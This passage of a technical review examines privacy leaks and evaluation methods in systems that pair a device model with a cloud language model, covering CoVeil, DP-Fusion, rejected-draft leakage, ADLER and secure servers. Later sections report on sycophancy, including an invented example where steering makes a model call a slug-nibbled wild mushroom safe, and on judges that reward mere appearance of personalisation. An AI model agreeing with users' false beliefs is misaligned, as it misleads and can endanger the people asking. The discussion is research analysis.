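The bracket $\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]$ is 1 for $a^*$ and 0 for every other token.

On MedPriv, this reduced the share of exposed private-evidence tokens from 56.6 to 13.7 per cent, a relative reduction of 75.7 per cent. On CommPriv, the relative reduction was 87.2 per cent. Accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. With more weight on privacy ($\lambda = 16$), exposure on MedPriv fell to 5.8 per cent, but accuracy fell to 51.9 per cent.

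The upload rule explains both why accuracy fell less and why the reduction in exposure is misleading. For any token other than $a^*$, both terms on the left are zero or positive, so CoVeil never uploads that token's probability, and the server receives at most one probability at each step. With $\lambda = 0$, which puts no weight on privacy, the device always uploads the probability of $a^*$ if $a^*$ is among the candidates, and this is enough for the server to choose it. The answer therefore stays essentially the same, and exposure on MedPriv is already down to 13.7 per cent.

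In effect, the device tells the server which token to write, as it does in device-side fusion, and adds that token's probability. The server can therefore learn at least as much as it does from device-side fusion, for which the same test gives an exposure of 43.0 per cent. The score for cloud-side fusion differs because its test counts only the uploaded tokens. A real provider would also have the answer so far, and could use its own model to make the lists used in the device-side test. By that measure, exposure with CoVeil would be close to 43 per cent. The reduction of up to 87.2 per cent applies only to the uploaded probabilities.

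For device-side fusion, CoVeil can only change which token the device picks. It gives up some fused probability to avoid tokens that the device model favours much more than the cloud model does. The benefit is small:

| | Private-evidence tokens exposed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MedPriv, no defence | 43.0% | 59.3% |
| MedPriv, $\lambda = 1$ | 40.4% | 56.3% |
| MedPriv, $\lambda = 2$ | 33.2% | 41.4% |
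| CommPriv, no defence | 36.7% | 70.6% |
| CommPriv, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 35.5% | 66.9% |

The privacy term also works against personalisation, because it penalises the difference between the device and cloud models that reflects the user's preferences. In the three-food example, the device model gives tofu a probability of 0.50 and the cloud model gives it 0.10. Averaging the two with a weight of 0.7 on the device model puts tofu first, at 0.38. With $\lambda = 1$, however, the privacy penalty is too high, so the device uploads nothing and the cloud model chooses steak. The device-side version also chooses steak at this setting.

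### What differential privacy would guarantee

DecodeLeak tests particular attacks, and a better attacker might recover more. Differential privacy instead limits what any attacker could learn, whatever method the attacker uses. Suppose two inputs $D$ and $D'$ differ only in one protected part. A randomised method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs $S$,

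$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, the output is almost equally likely with or without the protected part. If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the odds that the part was present can change by at most 11 per cent when someone sees the output. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CoVeil gives no such limit. Its $\lambda$ is only a weight in a trade-off.

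Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, applied this guarantee to text generation. They had a single model paraphrase documents containing names, dates and other sensitive details. At each step, the model runs once with the sensitive details and once without them, and the software mixes the two distributions:

$$p = w\,p_{\text{private}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{public}}$$

It chooses the largest weight $w$ that keeps the mixture within a fixed Rényi divergence of $p_{\text{public}}$. Rényi divergence generalizes the KL divergence and is easier to add up over many steps.

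Small limits on single tokens still add up to a large one for a whole answer. With one group of protected details and the paper's settings, the formula for $T$ tokens simplifies to

$$\varepsilon = 4\beta T + 6.9$$

where the divergence at each token may be at most $2\beta$. Even with the strictest limit in the main experiments, 0.01 per token, a 300-token recipe has an $\varepsilon$ of 12.9. The formal guarantee would then allow the odds to change by a factor of about 400,000. In the experiments, $\varepsilon$ was between 16 and 66.

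Actual attacks were much less successful than these limits allow. Thareja and colleagues gave an attacker the paraphrase and five candidates for each hidden detail, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The most successful attack found the right candidate in 62.7 per cent of cases with an ordinary paraphrase and in 26 to 29 per cent with DP-Fusion. It succeeded in 27.7 per cent of cases when the model had seen only a redacted document, because the surrounding text gave clues. Against these attacks, DP-Fusion therefore protected the details about as well as deleting them. DecodeLeak lacks a baseline like the redacted document.

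The guarantee covers only details marked as sensitive. As with PRISM's risk score, software that looks for names and dates would miss many preferences. The phone could instead mark the user's whole history, but the guarantee would then limit how much that history could personalize the answer. In the three-food example, the user's history lowers the device model's probability for steak from 0.50 to 0.10. DP-Fusion would lower it only to 0.46 at its strictest setting and to 0.36 at the loosest setting in the main experiments.

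Protecting a single takeaway order would conflict less with personalisation. Removing one order from three years of history barely changes the suggestions. The phone could therefore hide whether she ordered from Gino's last Friday and still use her diet, but the provider could learn that she is vegetarian.

### Rejected drafts

When the device model writes the drafts, the provider can receive personal details that never appear in the answer. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether she can transfer 5,000 dollars. The device model has her bank statement and drafts a reply that includes her balance. The cloud model rejects the draft and answers instead that the transfer depends on her balance. The final answer omits the figure, but the server has already received it in the draft.

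To test whether rejected drafts leak private text, Yuan and colleagues hid a random six-digit account code in a document and asked for it. Standard speculative decoding never put the code in the answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions the server received all six digits in rejected drafts. The test did not count partial leaks. They also prove that, in the worst case, rejected drafts can reveal the entire private context while the answer reveals nothing about it. Checking the answers for personal details therefore cannot show that this kind of drafting is safe.

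SpecSteer's design has the same weakness, although nobody seems to have measured how much it leaks. The device sends only token numbers, which Lv and colleagues describe as preserving privacy, but anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn these numbers back into words. At the default setting, the server rejects nearly half of the drafted tokens it checks, and it also receives the tokens that follow a rejected one in the same block.

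The server's copy of the small model could make these drafts more revealing. If the phone drafts "Gino's" and the copy, which lacks the personal context, gives that name a probability of one in a million, the name almost certainly came from the user's history. A provider could search for such tokens automatically. Lv and colleagues suggest that developers could add protection for the output tokens, but SpecSteer includes none.

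Letting the cloud model write the drafts avoids this problem, because the device's rejected candidates stay on the phone. But the provider can still learn from which drafts the device rejects. Yuan and colleagues analyse a method in which the cloud draws a draft at random and the device accepts or replaces it according to the personal context. If the context had no influence, the device would accept every draft, so a single rejection proves that the context changed the token's probability, even if only slightly. Limiting how far each token's distribution may move therefore does not limit what the provider learns from the draft and the answer together. P³ works differently, but its rejections could reveal information in a similar way.

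### Limiting what the answer reveals

Yuan and colleagues designed the ADLER protocol to prevent leaks beyond what the answer itself reveals. The cloud model streams its most likely continuation, along with the probabilities of the top candidates at each position. The device chooses every token itself and sends nothing as long as its choices match the stream. When a choice differs, the device sends the answer so far, and the cloud model continues from there.

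Every message from the device is therefore the beginning of the final answer. If $X$ is the private context, $T$ the transcript, $V$ the request, $R$ the server's own random choices and $Y$ the answer, then

$$I(X;T\mid V,R,Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. In words, someone who knows the request, the server's random choices and the answer learns nothing more about the private context from the messages. This holds even if the provider is malicious, although it does not cover the timing of the messages. CoSteer also sends only tokens from the answer, but it needs a round trip for each one. On maths problems, ADLER reduced the estimated communication time per answer from 29.6 to 5.4 seconds.

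The device limits what the answer itself reveals by keeping a running total, which Yuan and colleagues call a ledger. For each token, it adds the KL divergence between the personalised distribution and one based only on the cloud model's reply. When the total reaches a set limit, the device stops personalising.

In the three-food example, moving from the cloud model's distribution to the fused one uses 0.46 nats, so a budget of 4 nats would cover eight such choices. Style could use up a budget faster because it affects so many tokens. At an average of 0.1 nats per token, a 16-nat budget would run out about halfway through a 300-token recipe. Budgets also add up across separate answers, so ten recipes with 4 nats each could reveal up to 40 nats.

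With a budget of 4 nats, the provider has at most a 34 per cent chance of guessing a random six-digit code. That is a weak guarantee for a bank code, but in the test with hidden codes, no answer contained the code at a budget of either 4 or 16 nats.

Useful answers can cost much more. Yuan and colleagues tested ADLER on maths problems in which the cloud model saw every number masked. The share of correct answers was:

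| | 0.5B device model | 1.5B device model |
|---|---|---|
| Device model alone | 41% | 67% |
| ADLER with an unlimited budget | 83% | 85% |
| Cloud model writes a program and the device runs it | 69% | 69% |
| Cloud model sees the full problem | 92% | 92% |

The version without a limit used 52 to 72 nats per answer on average, because the written solutions contained the real numbers. With a limit of 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed close to that of the cloud model without the numbers. A limit of 64 nats recovered about two-thirds of the gain.

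In the program-based alternative, the cloud model writes instructions with placeholders and the device fills in the numbers offline, so the server receives no information about them. Like local rewriting, this works better for details that can be filled in separately, such as the names in an invitation, than for preferences that shape the whole response, such as a diet that changes an entire recipe.

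### Sending the context to a secure server

Apple and Google offer another option, which is to send personal data to a server designed to stop the provider from reading it. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices, and Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

Apple and Google both rely on attestation, in which the server's hardware provides cryptographic proof of what software the server is running. The user's device checks this proof before it sends encrypted data. Apple states that its servers delete the data after answering, that its staff cannot access the data during processing, and that outside researchers can inspect the published software. Google runs its Gemini models in protected hardware and states that even Google cannot read the data.

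The large model can then use the full personal context, which avoids the quality lost by steering it with a small model, and an answer needs only one round trip. The system also protects the answer, which the operator of an ordinary server can read under device-side fusion. If the system works as described, the provider doesn't learn that the user asked about dinner or that she got a tofu recipe.

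The main risk is that an attacker could exploit a flaw in the hardware or the published software to read the user's entire context, including details irrelevant to her request, such as a diagnosis or religious diet. With device-side fusion, the same attacker would get only her requests and answers, and would have to infer the rest. The user also has to trust a company that designs the server, writes its software and runs the model. Outside inspection reduces the trust required, but most users cannot check the inspectors' work.

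Secure servers also limit the user to models that the operator installs. Someone who chooses another company's model, or runs an open-weight model on an ordinary rented server, does not get this protection.

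## What the evaluations measure, and when preferences conflict

Slower answers and added privacy risks are worth accepting only if the answers suit users better. Few experiments on combined models asked users whether they did. Most instead measured how closely the answers resembled something the user had once written, or used a language model to grade them or a reward model to score them.

### Matching a past text

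Each item in LaMP and LongLaMP consists of a writing request, earlier texts by a real person, and the text that person wrote for the request. The expected outputs are short in LaMP and longer in LongLaMP. The person's text serves as the correct answer, so software can score thousands of outputs without human judges.

If an output shares $m$ words with the real text, and the two have $c$ and $r$ words, the usual form of ROUGE-1 is

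$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

which papers often multiply by 100. ROUGE-L, as *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) explains, uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between.

Suppose a customer wrote "This pan heats fast and cleans easily". The output "It warms up quickly and washing it is simple" means the same but shares only the word "and", so it scores 12.5 on ROUGE-1. "This pan heats slowly and never cleans easily" means the opposite but scores 80 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. METEOR, which also counts synonyms as matches, would narrow the gap, but the wrong review would still score higher.

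Resemblance to the user's own writing is a reasonable goal for an email that should sound like its sender, but it is less suitable when the user wants help. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) point out that tests of resemblance assume a model cannot write anything better than the user's own text. Someone who asks for help with an abstract may be hoping for a better one than they would write themselves.

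Averages can also hide worse results for individual users. In *CoSteer*, steering raised the average ROUGE-1 for abstracts by about 3 points with the Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B models, while scores for individual abstracts had a standard deviation of about 9. The average gain is statistically significant, but many users' abstracts could still have gotten worse.

### Invented users and one-word preferences

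In the CoGenesis tests, OpenAI's models invented most of the users and graded the answers. *CoSteer* averages five grades from GPT-4o, which reduces random variation but not any bias they share.

Invented users are also easier to understand than real ones. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model extract lasting facts about users from real and synthetic conversations. Human annotators found an additional 22 per cent of these facts problematic when the conversations were real. In more than half of the problematic cases, the model had generalised too far, for instance by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. A model on a phone that reads takeaway orders could similarly conclude that its owner is vegan from one vegan meal ordered for a guest.

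In *CoSteer*'s stated-preference tests, the scores from the reward model ArmoRM-8B seem partly to reflect general quality. A model that receives no instruction writes the same answer whichever preference ArmoRM scores. These are the averages for such answers:

| | "Verbose" | "Concise" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B without instruction | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B without instruction | 0.69 | 0.70 |

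The larger model's answers can hardly be both wordier and more concise than the smaller model's. They are probably just better, so a higher "concise" score after steering doesn't necessarily mean that the answers became more concise.

Xie and colleagues say that most evaluations of this kind simulate user satisfaction and that studies share no common standard. Most of the benchmarks also treat a person's preferences as fixed, so they cannot measure how quickly a system adjusts when those preferences change, such as when a user gives up dairy.

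### Automatic judges compared with people

Some studies find that language models and people agree closely when judging answers. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students made 419 comparisons between answers written for given profiles, and the automatic judge matched the majority 90 per cent of the time. The answers came from small models before and after fine-tuning, so many of the comparisons may have been easy. *CARD* (2026) reports strong correlations between automatic and human scores on LaMP, highest for paper titles and somewhat lower for paraphrased tweets, where taste matters more.

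In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 choose answers on behalf of 50 famous people, and human annotators agreed with 78 per cent of its choices. But these annotators, like the graduate students, were guessing what someone else would like. The paper cites earlier findings that GPT-4 can predict a person's preferences about as well as a third party can, but less reliably than that person can.

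Agreement was weaker when people compared personalised answers with generic ones. Zhang and colleagues gave five recent models facts about real users that annotators had already judged relevant to the request. Three annotators compared the personalised answers with generic ones, making 1,101 judgements in all. They rated the personalised answer equal or worse in 54.6 per cent of cases. All the automatic judges gave higher ratings than the humans did.

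The best automatic judge's ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. That is low, but the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325. The inflated scores are a bigger problem, because an experiment that relies on them can show a benefit that people don't notice.

One cause seems to be that some judges reward the appearance of personalisation. Several open-weight judges rated answers higher when they included phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but these phrases made almost no difference to the human ratings. In a more extreme case from *APM* (2026), researchers told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them. An automatic judge's score for personalisation rose by 369 per cent, and its score for overall quality fell by about a fifth.

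Two other results suggest that the type of metric matters less than checking it against human ratings. In *Puda* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores correlated at only 0.45 to 0.53 with those of eight human evaluators. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026) compared 32 ways of scoring personal style in ten languages and found that even simple measures of word overlap could match strong language-model judges once calibrated to human ratings. *CoSteer* reports overlap scores without this calibration.

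The study by Balepur and colleagues is more informative because people judged answers to their own questions. Their tool infers a profile from scientific papers a user selects, suggests ways to tailor a literature report, and writes the report. Twenty-one computer scientists each brought five papers and three questions to 90-minute sessions. They were satisfied with 73 per cent of the profile statements, suggestions and tailored report content.

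The other 27 per cent included nine common problems that the automatic metrics had missed, such as profiles that overstated a user's expertise and suggestions that narrowed the question too much. Balepur and colleagues then asked four language models to predict which outputs the users had disliked. None of the four did significantly better than a judge that always answered "liked", which would be right two-thirds of the time because there were two liked outputs for every disliked one.

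In tests with simulated users, an automatic judge chose personalised suggestions over generic ones 91 to 95 per cent of the time. The five students in a pilot study liked the two kinds of suggestions about equally, although all five preferred the personalised reports. These groups are small and from a single profession, but the gap between the simulated results and the students' responses to the suggestions is large.

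Studies with real end users are rare. Balepur and colleagues examined 31 personalisation papers from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and found that only two included such a study. Among methods that could combine a phone with a cloud model, UserAlign is an exception, because many participants in its experiment chose answers according to their own taste.

### The alternatives a fair test would include

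A user who is considering a two-model system has simpler options. She could let the device model answer alone with her full context, or use the cloud model without any context. She could also send the cloud model a short note, such as "vegetarian, under thirty minutes", or send it everything. A fair test would compare the combined system with all four. The main comparisons in the papers include these:

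| Experiment | Device model alone, with context | Cloud model alone | Cloud model with a short note | Cloud model with full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSteer, writing tasks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CoSteer, one-word preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same as the note |
| CoGenesis | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SpecSteer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| P³ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Preference agents | A fine-tuned model instead | Yes | Yes, this is the method | A few example texts |
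| PAD and CLIPer | No, the small model only scores text | Yes | Yes | Same as the note |

None of the four experiments with long personal contexts tested a short note in the prompt, although it is the option that most people could use today without installing anything. In experiments that did include it, CLIPer barely did better than prompting, and PAD's advantage was modest. In *CoSteer*, the cloud model with the instruction in its prompt scored higher than the steered model in 15 of 20 combinations of model pair and preference.

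Those preferences fit into a word or two, which favours the note. The note might do less well on LongLaMP, where the personal context is five earlier texts. In *Puda*, an automatic judge rated personalisation higher with long summaries of a user's profile than with short ones. How much personalisation a short note loses in two-model systems is unknown, but it would be easy to measure because the device model could write the note for each request.

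A fair comparison would also count what each option reveals about the user. If steering a recipe towards tofu already reveals her diet, the note would reveal little more.

### Flattery and factual accuracy

A user can prefer a wrong answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Methods that steer a model with personal context are vulnerable to sycophancy because that context contains the user's beliefs as well as their tastes.

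Suppose the vegetarian picks wild mushrooms and has often written in old messages that a mushroom is safe if slugs have eaten it, which is false. She asks whether a nibbled mushroom is safe, and the cloud model gives "no" a probability of 0.95 and "yes" 0.05. If her history makes the device model's odds for "yes" ten times higher, steering at a strength of 1 raises the cloud model's probability for "yes" to 0.34. At CoSteer's default strength of 1.78, it rises to 0.76, so the more likely answer becomes "yes", which is wrong and dangerous.

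This example is invented, but researchers have measured related effects in single models given a profile or memory of the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more frequent agreement with users. But memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it built them poorly, and user context did not increase it in GPT 5.1.

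*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how much sycophancy depends on who the user is. Only 5.5 per cent of the sycophantic cases were specific to a few profiles, meaning that at most a quarter of the profiles triggered sycophancy on the same question. Most cases occurred with most profiles, so having a profile may make a model more agreeable, whatever the profile contains.

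This kind of flattery can be hard to spot. In the same study, a judge looked for signs that the profile had shaped each answer. With only a profile as context, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.02 and 0.22 on this measure, yet both were sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which the model answers the same question with no profile, with the user's profile, and with a very different person's profile. If the wrong profile increased flattery as much as the right one, the flattery would have little to do with the user's views.

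Sycophancy can take several forms. *OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes between accepting a user's factual errors, confirming memories of things that never happened, and deferring to the user's values. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) separates emotional support from agreement about facts and opinions. Personalisation increased emotional support, but its effect on the model's independence depended on the model's role. Users often want a warmer tone, so a test that treats all accommodation as sycophancy would overstate the harm.

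Personal context can also directly cause factual errors. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) attributes these errors to personal signals that bias a model towards content that fits the user but is wrong. The researchers report that their remedy restores accuracy on their own test set without making the answers less personal.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to a phone that steers a cloud model. *CoSteer* uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions, but scores the answers only for style. Accuracy would need to be tested separately from user satisfaction too, since someone wrongly told that her mushroom is safe may be perfectly satisfied with the answer.

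One possible safeguard is to decide, before steering begins, which personal facts should affect an answer. Zhang and colleagues found that people judged about 20 per cent of the facts relevant to a request, while language models selected 40 to 60 per cent. The researchers then trained a 4B model on human judgements, which raised the share of its selections that people agreed with from 27 to 61 per cent. The best of the larger models without such training reached 37 per cent. The trained model also learned that "the user is creative" should not change a basic definition. A model of this size could run on a laptop and switch off steering for questions of fact.

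### User control and provider limits

Adjusting a model's token scores can change its style, but it can also weaken the safety training its provider gave it. Tang and colleagues tested refusals, reasoning and factual accuracy, and report that training on personal preferences made models worse at some tasks outside the training data. They also report that removing the description of the person from the prompt could reduce the damage.

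One argument for user control is that most preferences affect nobody else, so a provider has little reason to overrule someone who wants blunt criticism, halal recipes or no small talk. Guan and colleagues warn that setting a model's goals centrally risks imposing its developers' values on everyone. The user is also the best person to correct a mistaken profile. Participants in the study by Balepur and colleagues could edit or disable every inference about themselves, and some wanted more control, including a switch to turn off the tailored suggestions. Storing the profile on the user's phone makes such controls easy to provide.

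The case for provider limits is that following a user's preferences can harm other people, or harm the user in ways she doesn't notice. Helping someone deceive a relative, for example, could harm the relative. A user who enjoys being agreed with may not realise that she is getting worse advice.

Guan and colleagues propose putting general values first, but people could still disagree about what honesty requires. In one example from their survey, two users ask what happens after death. One prefers a biological explanation and the other prefers comfort from Christian teaching, and Guan and colleagues count both answers as acceptable personalisation. A critic could call the second answer flattery, while a believer could object to a provider that refused to give it. The mushroom question is easier because the answer does not depend on anyone's values and a mistake could poison the person asking.

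A provider's ability to enforce limits depends partly on the access it offers. If it accepts only written preferences, its model can follow most of them and decline a few. If it also exposes token scores, it shares control of the answer with software on the user's device, and must rely more on checking the text and on its terms of use. If the user runs an open-weight model on a rented server, she makes most of these decisions herself.
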